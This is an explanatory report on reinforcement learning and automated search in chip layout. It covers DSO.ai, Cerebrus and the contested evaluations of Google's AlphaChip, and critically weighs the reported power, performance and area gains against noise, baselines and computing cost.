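# Synopsys DSO.ai and reinforcement learning for chip design

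## How a chip is laid out and how a better layout is recognised

Synopsys DSO.ai is a program that chooses settings for electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software engineers use to design and check chips. Synopsys launched it in March 2020 and built it on reinforcement learning (RL), a method in which a program learns which actions to take from the scores they receive. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the EDA market. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85% and their 2025 revenues at about $8 billion, $5.3 billion and a little over $2 billion respectively. Cadence sells a direct rival to DSO.ai called Cerebrus.

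Whether such a program makes better chips depends on what counts as a better layout, which is easier to understand after learning how engineers produce one.

### From code to tape-out

Engineers begin a chip design by writing code at the register-transfer level (RTL), which states what values the circuit's registers hold at each tick of its clock and what logic computes the next ones. A counter that adds one at every tick takes about ten lines. RTL does not specify where the counter will sit on the silicon. Engineers test the code extensively before they freeze it, and *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) puts this testing at up to 70% of a project's total effort. The design flow, a sequence of tool steps, then turns the RTL into a layout ready for manufacture.

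The first step is logic synthesis, in which a tool translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The tool selects the gates from a standard-cell library, a catalogue of ready-made cells that usually comes from the chip manufacturer. The library includes the same gate in several strengths, and for an advanced process it has tens of thousands of entries. Synopsys created the commercial market for synthesis tools with Design Compiler in 1987, and Kundojjala and colleagues report that it still has about 84% of that market.

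Floorplanning sets the chip's outline and the positions of its pins and macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories. Engineers also plan the grid of wires that carries power at this stage. Google's AlphaChip, a learned agent, works only on this step, where it places macros. Placement then arranges the millions of standard cells in rows, close enough to keep the wires short but with enough room for them to fit. Clock tree synthesis builds the branching network that delivers the clock signal to all registers as close to simultaneously as possible. Routing draws the remaining wires through a stack of metal layers, about ten in a cheap phone chip and up to 19 in a large AI processor. Engineers lay out most advanced chips with Cadence's Innovus, Synopsys's IC Compiler II or Synopsys's newer Fusion Compiler, which combines synthesis with placement and routing.

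The layout then goes through final checks, which engineers call signoff. A timing tool checks every signal path with slow and fast transistors, at low and high voltages, and at low and high temperatures. Other tools compare the layout with the netlist and test it against the manufacturer's geometric rules, of which there are more than 25,000 for a 3-nanometre process. Siemens is strongest in this last kind of check. When the layout passes every check, the team sends the manufacturer a file of shapes, a step called tape-out. The first chips come back about 8 to 12 weeks later. A serious error found at that point delays the product by six months to a year. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that such an error costs $50–100 million for a leading-edge chip.

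In practice, the steps do not always run in order. If a layout cannot be routed, the team may have to return to synthesis. Fixing one slow path may also break another, as Reddi and Tschand explain in *Week 11 Part 1* (2024), a primer for a Harvard course. Repeating these steps is slow. Andrew Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California San Diego, estimated in 2018 that a single pass from RTL to finished layout can easily take two weeks for a block of ten million cells (*New Directions for Learning-Based IC Design Tools and Methodologies*).

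### Power, performance and area

Engineers judge a layout by its PPA: the power it uses, its performance (in practice mostly the clock rate it reaches) and the area of silicon it covers. Improving any of these is worth money. A layout 5% smaller gives roughly 5% more chips from the same wafer, and using less power can keep a phone chip cool enough to use.

Speed, power and area trade off against one another. To speed up a slow path, an engineer can swap in larger gates, but these take more room and use more energy each time they switch. Extra registers can break a long path into two shorter ones, but they take up area and use power on every clock tick. Raising the clock rate also increases power because the circuit switches more often. A piece of RTL therefore has no single best layout, and a product team chooses from the Pareto front, the set of layouts that no other layout beats on all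 measures at once.

Clock rate needs a more exact measure than the other two. Between one tick and the next, a signal has to leave a register, pass through gates and wires, and settle at the next register. Slack is the time left over. Suppose a circuit has a target of 1,000 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per clock cycle, or 1 GHz, and its slowest path needs 1,050 picoseconds. The slack on that path is minus 50 picoseconds, and the chip reaches only about 952 MHz. Engineers call this the worst negative slack, and it sets the clock rate. They also report the total negative slack, which adds up the shortfalls at all the points where signals arrive late and gives an idea of how much repair work remains. If signals in this circuit also arrive 30 and 10 picoseconds late at two other points, the total is minus 90 picoseconds.

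A percentage improvement in slack can overstate the gain in clock speed. If a new layout of the same circuit raises the worst slack from minus 50 to minus 25 picoseconds, the worst slack has improved by 50%, but the clock rate rises only from 952 to 976 MHz, about 2.5%.

### The design space

A layout depends on many choices that engineers make before the tools start. Kahng (2018), in *Reducing Time and Effort in IC Implementation*, counted well over ten thousand combinations of commands and options in a single place-and-route tool, not including the timing targets, the floorplan and the choice of cells. All the combinations possible for a circuit make up its design space. Different combinations often lead to drastically different power, performance and area (PPA), according to *CROP* (2025), a study of automatic parameter tuning. Engineers have traditionally searched by trial and error,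 with each run taking hours or days.

In a hypothetical but moderate example, twenty settings with four possible values each give 4<sup>20</sup> combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A team that can keep 30 runs going in parallel, at 12 hours a run, completes 60 a day and 600 in ten days, which covers about one combination in 1.8 billion. Trying them all at that pace would take about 50 million years. The practical problem is therefore to choose the 600 trials well and use the early results to choose later ones.

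A reinforcement learning (RL) program works in a loop. It reads a state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its later choices to increase the total reward. Kahng gives a small example from routing. A router removes rule violations over 20 to 40 passes, which can take days, and some runs are hopeless from early on. The state is the number of violations left and the change since the previous pass. The actions are GO and STOP. Each further pass earns a small negative reward, and finishing with few violations earns a large positive one. From 1,400 log files of past runs, the method produced something like a blackjack player's strategy card. The router should stop when there are very many violations, go on when there are few, and go on with a middling number if it is falling.

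In a search over tool settings, the action is a choice of settings for the next run and the reward is a score for the resulting layout. Andersen (2022) drew DSO.ai as a loop with these labels in a Synopsys presentation, *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design*. The main difficulty is that each reward takes a long time to obtain. Reddi and Tschand report a comparison by Mark Ren of Nvidia that a program learning to write software can run its tests thousands of times an hour, while one learning chip design might get one or two results a day. Parallel runs help, but reinforcement learning often needs far more than hundreds of trials.

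Simpler methods can also learn from a small number of runs. Kahng describes one that treats each target clock rate as a slot machine with unknown odds and tries the more successful rates more often. It searched for the fastest workable clock rate of a small processor core, within fixed limits on power and area, in 40 rounds of five parallel runs. To show an advantage for RL in particular, a study has to compare it with methods like this one as well as with an engineer working by hand.

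### What counts as a gain

A gain is the percentage by which a result improves on a baseline, the result it is compared with. For example, if the baseline layout drew 500 milliwatts and the new one drew 475, the gain would be 5%. This figure is informative only if the new layout reaches the same clock rate in about the same area, because slowing the clock by 5% would cut switching power by 5% without improving the layout.

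Both layouts must also implement the same circuit in the same manufacturing process, since a newer process has smaller cells that use less power regardless of layout. A claim of "5% better" is nearly meaningless unless readers know whether the baseline is the tool's default settings or a specialist's best result after weeks of tuning.

It also matters where in the flow a layout is measured, because a gain reported halfway through may be gone by the end. In 2010 Jeong and Kahng, in *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation*, synthesised an encryption circuit for eight clock periods, then placed and routed every version for the same period of 2 nanoseconds. The netlist that looked worst after synthesis had the best timing at signoff.

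In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) carefully compared macro placements from seven sources, including human experts. They used the same circuits, processes and commercial flow for each, and measured PPA after routing. For a four-core processor design, they reported that a learned placer trained from scratch used about 19,000 CPU-hours (counting one graphics processor as ten CPUs). Simulated annealing, a much older method that improves a placement through random changes, used 896, and a commercial placer used 2.6.

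A comparison of layouts should account for the effort spent on each, because the tools are noisy. Jeong and Kahng made tiny changes to the timing and floorplan inputs of place-and-route tools, which should have made almost no difference. In one processor block with a target of 1,200 picoseconds, the worst slack ranged from minus 96 to minus 287 picoseconds, the difference between running at roughly 770 and 670 MHz. They used an old 65-nanometre process, but Kahng found the same behaviour on a more modern one. Area varied by nearly 11% at the most ambitious clock target, and the outcomes of more than 70 nearly identical runs followed a normal distribution.

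Suppose, for illustration, that results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%. A single run would typically land near the average, while the best of ten would beat it by about 1.5%, the best of a hundred by 2.5%, and the best of 600 by about 3%, without any learning. Someone who compared the best of 600 automatic runs with one ordinary run would therefore report a gain of about 3% even if the program picked its settings at random. If an engineer had already kept the best of ten runs, chance would still give the program a lead of about 1.5%.

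The 3% gain is real, since the best layout is 3% better than the average one and the team can manufacture it. Jeong and Kahng recommended this method of running the flow many times with negligible changes to the inputs and keeping the best result. A customer may be happy to pay for a program that does this unattended. But the gain then comes from computing time, so the natural way to test whether learning helps is to compare it with a random search that uses the same number of runs.

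Picking the single best result can also mislead about what caused it. *Automatic Datapath Optimization using E-Graphs* (2022) synthesised 30 variants of each of several filter designs, differing only in details that don't affect function, such as variable names. One design was smaller on average, but another produced the smallest single result.

Whether a standard deviation of 1% is realistic depends heavily on the measure. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026), which describes a system for placing macros, reports a spread among candidate layouts of the same circuit of about 1.6% of the mean for power and 0.3% for area, but 44% for worst slack and 80% for total slack. The slack percentages are so high partly because slack is a small difference between two large numbers. The candidates differed on purpose, so the spread is only a rough guide to noise, and the area figure is far below the swings that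 Kahng saw near the limit of a circuit's speed. If the spread were all noise, the best of 600 runs would beat the average by nearly 5% in power and by less than 1% in area through luck alone.

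## How DSO.ai and Cadence Cerebrus choose tool settings, and what gains are reported

DSO.ai goes back to 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Three Synopsys engineers, Joe Walston, Stelios Diamantidis and Thomas Andersen, saw a chance to apply the same kind of learning to chip-design tools. Sassine Ghazi, who then ran the company's design group, set a six-month deadline for a first working version, according to Synopsys' *How AI Revolutionized EDA Tools and Silicon Chip Design* (2023). Ghazi wanted the eight-person team to include RL specialists from outside EDA because he expected industry experts to fall back on familiar methods.

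Synopsys (2020) announced DSO.ai on 11 March 2020 and named a later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, as its inspiration. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing millions of games against itself, which was practical because each game took very little computation. Trials in chip design take much more, and much of what Synopsys has disclosed about DSO.ai concerns ways to learn from fewer of them.

### The DSO.ai loop

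An engineer gives DSO.ai a circuit, a set of targets and a list of things it may change. The list can go well beyond tool settings: Andersen includes timing constraints, the choice of library cells, the floorplan and the supply voltage. Verma (2024), an architect at Synopsys, described the search itself in *DSO.ai*. It works roughly like this:

1. The program picks several combinations of settings and starts a run for each on a computing cluster. The runs use Synopsys's own layout tools, Fusion Compiler or IC Compiler II.
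2. During the runs it collects timing, power and area figures, along with congestion maps (which show where wires are too crowded), the slowest signal paths and the positions of cells.
3. It can stop a run, modify it, or fork it into copies that continue with different settings.
4. A learned model uses the results to choose the settings for the next runs.

In RL terms, the state might be a newly synthesized netlist. The action is to place it with certain options, the next state is the placed netlist, and the program receives an intermediate reward, such as a score for congestion. Suppose the program starts 30 placements of one netlist and 20 of them turn out badly congested. It can stop those 20 and use the machines to route the other ten in several ways. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the early score predicts the quality of the final layout. Early scores can mislead, as with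 Jeong and Kahng's encryption circuit, whose worst-looking netlist ended up with the best timing.

DSO.ai also reuses what it has learned from earlier jobs. Verma calls the first search on a new circuit a "cold start". When the engineers revise the RTL, a "warm start" refines the earlier result, and near tape-out the program can rerun the best settings found so far. For a different circuit, it favours settings that worked on similar circuits.

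Neither Andersen nor Verma gives the reward formula, the learning algorithm or the number of runs a typical job takes. Outside researchers disagree about what kind of program DSO.ai is. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2025), in *ORFS-agent*, list it under Bayesian optimisation, a different search method from reinforcement learning. That label is hard to reconcile with Verma's account of states, actions and intermediate rewards, but nobody outside the company can settle the question without knowing the algorithm.

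### What a published tuner shows

Academic work gives a better idea of how such a program can learn. *VLSI Placement Parameter Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Agnesina, Chang and Lim, 2020) describes an RL tuner built for the placement step of Cadence's Innovus. Verma's paper on DSO.ai cites this work, but the citation doesn't show that Synopsys uses the same method.

Their tuner controls 12 settings with about six billion combinations. The state consists of the current settings and a numerical description of the netlist, including its size and how densely its parts connect. There are 11 actions, such as raising all the "effort" settings by one level, flipping the on/off settings, or doing nothing. The reward is the engineer's wire length minus the tuner's, divided by the engineer's. For the OpenPiton processor, the engineer's wire length was 5.26 metres and the tuner's was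 4.99, so the reward was about 0.05.

The tuner trained on 11 circuits for about 100 hours, which took 14,400 placements. Agnesina and colleagues then tried it on four new circuits, placing each one only once. The layouts used 5–11% less wire than those an engineer produced in 20 attempts. OpenTuner, an older automatic tuner that switches between standard search methods, cut the wire by 3–9% in 50 attempts.

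The gains in power were smaller. After routing, the RL layouts used 0.8–5.1% less power than the engineer's, but only 0.3–1.7% less than OpenTuner's. The single placement also doesn't include the 14,400 placements used to train the tuner. At 49 placements saved per circuit, the tuner would have to handle nearly 300 new circuits to make up for them. A large chip company might reach that number, especially if it reuses the tuner across many blocks and revisions.

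On the 11 training circuits, where both programs had about the same number of placements, RL did better on six, equally well on two and worse on three. In this study, then, most of the improvement over the engineer came from automatic search of any kind, and RL added a little more.

### Bayesian optimisation and language models

Bayesian optimisation is the main alternative to RL for choosing tool settings. After each run, it updates a statistical model that predicts the result of any combination of settings and how uncertain that prediction is. It then tries a combination that seems likely to either give a good result or improve the model. The basic method starts afresh with each circuit, whereas an RL program can learn a general rule for choosing settings and apply it to new circuits. Researchers are still improving the Bayesian approach, as in *Reshaping Bayesian Optimization for Design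 Space Optimization Towards Accurate and Irredundant Evaluation* (Jeon and Kim, 2026).

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *FastTuner*, compared reinforcement learning (RL) with Bayesian optimisation on Synopsys's IC Compiler II. Their RL program sets the tool's options one after another and receives a reward only at the end. Computing each reward would take hours, so a small neural network estimates it within seconds. In a longer version of the study, *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Efficient Physical Design Parameter Tuning* (2025), FastTuner's layouts for seven circuits used 9–12% less power than layouts made with the tool's automatic settings, compared with 6–9% less for Bayesian optimisation.

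This comparison favours RL, because the estimator had learned from 500 full runs of each circuit, while Bayesian optimisation had only 30 to 50. Hsiao and colleagues argue that their runs took little time because they were split across 16 machines, but they compare that time with the time for Bayesian runs done one after another. They also trained FastTuner on four circuits and applied it to three others without further training. On those three, Bayesian optimisation did up to 2% better on power, but it needed 35 to 50 runs per circuit, while FastTuner needed only one.

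Since 2025, researchers have also used language-model agents for tuning, which read the log files from earlier runs and propose the next settings. ORFS-agent does this for OpenROAD, an open-source set of layout tools, and can also call a Bayesian model. With recent language models, it beat OpenROAD's standard Bayesian tuner, AutoTuner, by up to 1.0% on wire length, 1.3% on clock period and 2.7% on a combined score, with 40% fewer runs. But by Ghose and colleagues' figures, the same agent with an older language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, would have done worse than AutoTuner on all three measures.

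*AgenticPD* (Ren, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) added a way to reuse partial results. One agent reviews all the layouts so far and decides where to resume, for example from a good placement that needs a different clock tree. Other agents then choose the settings for the remaining steps. With 20 trials for each method, AgenticPD reached the highest clock rate on all six test cases, 0.5–7.1% above AutoTuner and 0.7–5.8% above ORFS-agent. But 20 trials is very few for a Bayesian tuner, and on three of the six cases AutoTuner finished below the default settings. The result shows that language models can tune well with few trials, but it is only weak evidence about which method would do best with several hundred.

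None of these comparisons includes DSO.ai or Cerebrus. They also mostly use small circuits and older or simulated manufacturing processes, so a chip company can't use them to decide which commercial product to buy.

### Cerebrus

Cadence launched Cerebrus on 22 July 2021 (Cadence, 2021), 16 months after DSO.ai. It works in much the same way. An RL program starts many runs in parallel, stops unpromising ones early, and reuses its learned model on later designs. Unlike DSO.ai, it runs Cadence's tools, including Genus for synthesis and Innovus for placement and routing, so which of the two products a company can use depends largely on the tools it already has.

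Cadence has been a little more open about the size of a search. It told the journalist Ian Cutress that Cerebrus needs 50 to 200 iterations when it starts with an untrained model, and fewer if it can reuse a model from a similar circuit in the same process. *Cadence Cerebrus to Enable Chip Design with ML* (Cutress, 2021) also describes a replay feature that lets engineers step through the program's choices afterwards. Cutress knew of no other EDA company that offered this.

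The most detailed case for either product is a mobile phone processor in a 5-nanometre process. Hanchate (2022) reports in *Improving Chip Design Performance and Productivity Using Machine Learning* that one engineer ran Cerebrus with 30 parallel jobs for ten days. The clock rate rose by 420 MHz (14%) to about 3.5 GHz. Total power fell by 62 milliwatts (3%), and leakage, the power transistors waste when they aren't switching, fell by 26 milliwatts (7%).

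A 14% higher clock rate with lower power is a large gain, but Hanchate describes the starting point only as the "baseline". Cutress understood the comparison to be with the best hand-tuned design, although he wrote that the manual schedule of almost a dozen engineers working for several months was a prediction. If the baseline was the flow before anyone had tuned it, the result is much weaker evidence of how Cerebrus compares with an expert.

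### The reported gains

Most other results come from company announcements. The Fast Mode, a technology news site, and Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, published Synopsys's announcements about Samsung and about its first 100 tape-outs. Synopsys (2021) announced that the Japanese chipmaker Renesas had adopted DSO.ai, and Cadence (2022) reported on Cerebrus at MediaTek and Renesas.

| Product | Customer and date | Design | Claim | Baseline | Source |
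|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | Samsung, March 2020 | Not named | Better PPA in as few as 3 days | Samsung's earlier results; over a month of work by several experts | Synopsys |
| DSO.ai | Samsung, after autumn 2020 | High-performance chip | Over 100 MHz above target; weeks saved | The target; no manual result | The Fast Mode |
| DSO.ai | Renesas, April 2021 | Car chips | Expects better PPA | None | Synopsys |
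| DSO.ai | STMicroelectronics, 2023 | Arm processor core | Over 3 times the productivity in exploring layouts | Not given | Semiconductor Digest |
| DSO.ai | SK hynix, 2023 | One recent project | 15% less cell area; 5% smaller die | Not given | Semiconductor Digest |
| DSO.ai | First 100 tape-outs, 2023 | Various | Up to 25% less total power; over 3 times the productivity | Not given | Semiconductor Digest |
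| DSO.ai | Customers in a 2024 talk | Two advanced designs | 3% and 5% less total power | Not given | Verma |
| Cerebrus | Cadence's general claim, July 2021 | Various | Up to 20% better PPA; up to 10 times the productivity | A "manual approach" | Cadence |
| Cerebrus | Renesas, July 2021 | Not named | Over 10% better performance | Not given | Cadence |
| Cerebrus | Samsung Foundry, July 2021 | Critical blocks | Over 8% less power in a few days | Many months of manual work | Cadence |
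| Cerebrus | Not named, 2022 | 5 nm mobile processor | 14% higher clock rate; 3% less total power | "Baseline" | Hanchate |
| Cerebrus | MediaTek, June 2022 | One block | 5% less area; over 6% less power | Not given | Cadence |
| Cerebrus | Renesas, June 2022 | Processor | 75% better total negative slack | Not given | Cadence |

Every row comes from the seller or from a customer quoted in the seller's publicity. No row gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat the comparison, and most don't identify the baseline. Samsung's extra 100 MHz, for instance, is relative to its own target, and the announcement doesn't give the chip's clock rate. An extra 100 MHz would be a 10% gain on a 1 GHz chip but only about 3% on a 3 GHz chip.

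Figures given as "up to" have a different problem, because they show only the best case. A claim of up to 25% less power across 100 tape-outs could be true even if the typical saving were 3%. The more specific results for total power in the table range from 3% to a little over 8%, which seems a better guide to what a customer should expect.

Some of the other reported gains also sound larger than they are. Andersen describes a case where DSO.ai found a layout with 30% less leakage. In Hanchate's mobile processor, leakage made up about 18% of total power, so a 30% cut there would save only around 5% of the total. The 75% improvement at Renesas is in total negative slack, which can change greatly while the clock rate barely changes. STMicroelectronics measured its productivity in exploring layouts, and a program that launches runs all night without an engineer is almost certain to do well on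 that measure.

Part of the gains could also come from automatic tuners trying more settings than designers do. *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning* (2022) describes a test on industrial chips in which an automatic tuner had about 200 trials, while a designer would try about 30 settings by hand. If results vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 200 will beat the best of 30 by about 0.7% on average through luck. That is about a quarter of a 3% saving, but less than a tenth of an 8% saving.

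### Two products, the same customers

Samsung and Renesas appear in the table for both products. In April 2021, Satoshi Shibatani, a director at Renesas, said in Synopsys's announcement that he expected DSO.ai to find better layouts. Three months later, Cadence quoted him as saying that Cerebrus had improved performance by more than 10%. Different Samsung executives praised each product.

Companies can properly endorse both products, since large chip companies often use tools from both suppliers and Samsung Foundry manufactures chips for customers of both. But an endorsement of one product doesn't show that it is better than the other. If anything, the shared endorsements suggest that much of the benefit comes from automating the search, which both products do, and less from anything special in either one's algorithm.

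### What the gains cost

The announcements report engineers' time but give almost no information about the computing used. Hanchate's case used 30 jobs for ten days, or 300 job-days, for one processor. Each job also needs licences for the layout tools, which the same company sells. *Solvers, Engines, Tools and Flows* (Kahng, 2024) lists the cost of machine learning among the disappointments of the previous six years, and the slides for the same talk specify machines, licences and training passes. *Synopsys Brings Agentic Engineering Into Focus as AI-Driven Design Tests Productivity Limits* (Razdan, 2026) reports that efficiency gains from AI in chip design increasingly depend on more computing.

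A few percent less power or area easily justifies a few hundred job-days for a chip that sells in the tens of millions, but may not for one made in small numbers. A buyer would need the cost per run to work this out, and none of the announcements in the table gives it.

### The case for the claims

The best evidence for both products is that customers keep using them, since companies with experienced layout teams and their own measurements would be unlikely to keep paying for a program that didn't help. Synopsys counted 100 tape-outs with DSO.ai in early 2023. In March 2024, Verma put the number at more than 400 and said that nine of the ten largest semiconductor companies used the product. Synopsys has since extended it to designs that combine several chips in one package, under the name 3DSO.ai. Renesas had its first success with Cerebrus in 2021 and was using it widely in production a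 year later.

Tape-out counts are limited evidence. A chip counts even if engineers used DSO.ai on only one of its blocks, and a project presumably doesn't count if they tried the program and dropped it. This makes Verma's claim of "100% Better Results" less impressive than it sounds.

Kahng, who sells neither product, lists both among the field's successes, but he credits black-box search, in which a program tries settings and observes the results without needing to understand the tool. He considers whole design flows resistant to reinforcement learning because they are complex, slow and chaotic, and he describes plain repeated sampling as still a "workhorse". Results from the published tuners fit this view. Automatic search beat engineers and default settings by several percent, while reinforcement learning's lead over other automatic methods was usually much smaller. A 3–8% improvement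 in power is therefore believable for a block that nobody has tuned exhaustively, but the announcements don't show how much of DSO.ai's improvement comes from reinforcement learning.

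## AlphaChip and the dispute over learned block placement

DSO.ai and Cerebrus choose settings for layout tools, which then do the placement. AlphaChip, which Google researchers first described in 2020, does part of the placement itself, putting one macro on the chip with each action. Google has released much of the code, so outside researchers have been able to test AlphaChip in a way that nobody has tested the two commercial products. AlphaChip has done poorly in most of these tests. Google's researchers call the tests unfair, and some of their objections were valid when they made them.

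### One macro at a time

AlphaChip starts with an empty chip outline divided into a grid and places the macros in grid squares one at a time. Ariane, a small open-source processor used in most of the tests, requires 133 of these placements. A second algorithm then adds the standard cells in clusters, about 800 of them for Ariane's 83,000 cells. It treats the connections as springs and moves the clusters until the forces balance.

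Only then does the agent receive its reward, which is the negative of a cost:

reward = −(wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion)

The program estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the pins a wire must join and taking half its perimeter. Pins spread over 30 by 10 micrometres count as 40 micrometres of wire. Density measures how crowded the layout is with components, and congestion measures how crowded it is with wires. Google's best published run on Ariane scored 0.098 for wire length, 0.511 for density and 0.868 for congestion. With the last two each weighted at 0.5, the total cost was 0.787, of which wire length made up only an eighth. Cheng and colleagues used these weights on the advice of Google's engineers, although the public code gives density a weight of 1 by default.

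The formula contains no measure of timing or power. The agent also gets just one score for 133 decisions, so it needs many attempts to learn which were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this low sample efficiency among AlphaChip's weaknesses.

The agent reads the netlist with a graph neural network, which gives each component a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the lists of the components it connects to. The same network can read circuits of different sizes, so the agent can apply what it learned on one chip to another, as Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* explains. Google first trains the agent on blocks from earlier generations of its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, then trains it further on the new block. Pre-training on the earlier blocks is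 meant to make the agent faster and better. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours on Ariane to approach the result a pre-trained agent produced in six.

### Google's claims

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in June 2021, with results for five TPU blocks. They said it produced floorplans ready for manufacture in under six hours, while human experts needed months. They also reported beating simulated annealing and RePlAce, an open-source placer from Kahng's group that moves all components at once. The six-hour figure excluded pre-training, which took 48 hours on 20 other blocks. Anyone starting from scratch would have to add those 48 hours, though they matter little to a company that reuses the trained agent many times.

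In September 2024 the same researchers published an addendum in *Nature*, introduced the name AlphaChip and released a pre-trained model. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, plus seven in Google's Axion data-centre processor. Google DeepMind says the layouts used less wire on average than the TPU team's in all three generations. Neither account says how much the layouts improved the power use or speed of a finished chip. The phone-chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips.

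The chip-design researcher Igor Markov suspects that Google's use of AlphaChip is "dogfooding", the practice of using in-house methods even when they are inferior. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024), he suggests that Google may use AlphaChip on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a multibillion-dollar project and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts. Google does seem unlikely to knowingly weaken its own chips to support a research paper, but a layout can be good enough for a TPU without being better than what another placer would have produced.

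Google did make that comparison in an internal study in May 2020. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by final quality, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. Two equally good placers would produce a split at least as lopsided as 13 to 4 about one time in 20, so the second result is much stronger evidence. Google has published only these scores. According to Goldie and colleagues, the licences for commercial tools prohibit public comparisons.

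### Simulated annealing and the first tests

Simulated annealing starts with a rough layout and changes it at random, for instance by swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and sometimes keeps one that raises it, which helps it escape from layouts that no single small change would improve. The chance of keeping a bad change is e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>, where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the temperature starts at 0.005, which gives a change that adds 0.005 to the cost a 37% chance of being kept. Once the temperature has fallen to 0.001, the chance is less than 1%.

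Simulated annealing dates from the 1980s and needs no training. It can minimise exactly the same cost function as AlphaChip, so comparing the two is a natural test of whether learning helps. One version of annealing runs 80 searches in parallel and pauses nine times to copy the eight best layouts to all the searches.

A second team at Google, with outside co-authors, ran this test in the manuscript "Stronger Baselines". By Markov's account, they gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout, and gave both methods equal computing time. They used 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits from IBM. Annealing usually found better layouts sooner, and pre-training made little difference at best. On the IBM circuits, the learned agent did roughly 20% worse on wire length. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, shows a bad case in which the agent needed 60% more wire than RePlAce, and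 he blames the coarse grid for pushing small macros apart.

Google declined to publish the manuscript after its review committee decided that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. Both teams had access to TPU blocks but reached opposite results, which nobody outside Google can check. Google fired Satrajit Chatterjee, a researcher who worked on the manuscript, in 2022. He sued for wrongful termination, alleging research fraud, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

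Kahng's group presented the first detailed outside test in March 2023 at ISPD, a symposium on chip layout. Kahng had peer-reviewed the *Nature* paper and written an admiring commentary on it. Communications of the ACM (2023) reports that his group had to reverse-engineer parts of the method that Google hadn't released. The group tested Ariane, the four-core BlackParrot and the many-core MemPool Group, each in a 45-nanometre and a 12-nanometre process, as well as the IBM circuits. Annealing and human experts beat Google's method in most cases.

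Two of AlphaChip's critics gave further figures from this work in *Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University averaged wire lengths over 18 chips and found that Google's method used 35% more wire than RePlAce, while annealing used 17% more than RePlAce. Markov cited running times of 32 hours for Google's code, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence's commercial placer.

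Markov's 2024 article is a meta-analysis of these studies that concludes the *Nature* paper did not improve on existing methods. He presents the Google manuscript and the ISPD tests as separate evaluations that confirm each other. But Goldie and colleagues point out that the article doesn't disclose that he co-wrote the manuscript or that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. His 2023 preprint does disclose that Kahng supervised his doctorate in the 1990s. The ACM, which published the article, has since added an expression of concern and is investigating the article's content and disclosures. Markov's ties don't change the measurements in the studies he reviews, and the case against AlphaChip depends on those studies because his article contains no new experiments.

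### The objections and a second round of tests

Goldie and colleagues made four main objections to the ISPD tests: Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early and chosen unrepresentative circuits. Cheng's group then repeated the work with these objections in mind. An IEEE journal accepted the new version in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

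The lack of pre-training was the most serious gap in the ISPD tests. Goldie and colleagues compare them to judging AlphaGo on a version that had never seen a game of Go. Kahng's group replied that Google had released neither the 20 practice blocks nor the code for pre-training. Goldie and colleagues answer that pre-training just means running the method on several circuits, and that the public code always allowed this. The new tests start from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, which helped on large circuits. On an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, the agent failed to finish when trained from scratch but finished when pre-trained. On the ordinary Ariane, both versions took about the same time to reach a good layout, so the tests did not reproduce the five- to eightfold speed-up that Google's researchers had reported. Annealing still did better than the pre-trained agent on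 the enlarged Ariane, using an estimated 3.4 metres of wire against 3.9 and taking 10 hours against 189.

The computing gap with the *Nature* experiments is now much smaller. Those experiments used 16 graphics processors and 512 programs to try out placements, while the ISPD tests used eight processors and 26 programs. Cheng and colleagues raised the number of programs to 256 but kept eight graphics processors, because Google's researchers had recommended eight in a 2022 paper. At the Google Cloud prices they quote, running AlphaChip on BlackParrot at 7 nanometres would cost about $1,900, and running annealing would cost about $31. For a commercial chip, either sum is trivial if it produces a better layout.

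Cheng and colleagues also doubled the length of training and restarted failed runs at least twice. Some still failed, and two runs with the same settings on the same machine could end differently. On Google's own Ariane file, however, the pre-trained agent reached a cost of 0.761, compared with 0.750 for annealing. The agent's cost was better than the 0.787 that Google had published, so it is hard to argue that Cheng and colleagues were simply running the program badly.

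As for the circuits, Goldie and colleagues objected that Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wires become congested sooner. The new tests include ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Cheng and colleagues measured the total wire in these layouts after routing:

| Design in ASAP7 | Macros | Pre-trained AlphaChip | Simulated annealing | Cadence's placer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
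| Ariane | 133 | 1.01 m | 0.89 m | 0.84 m | 1.18 m |
| BlackParrot | 220 | 8.88 m | 7.27 m | 6.10 m | 6.52 m |
| MemPool Group | 324 | 27.21 m | 26.90 m | 23.26 m | 24.57 m |

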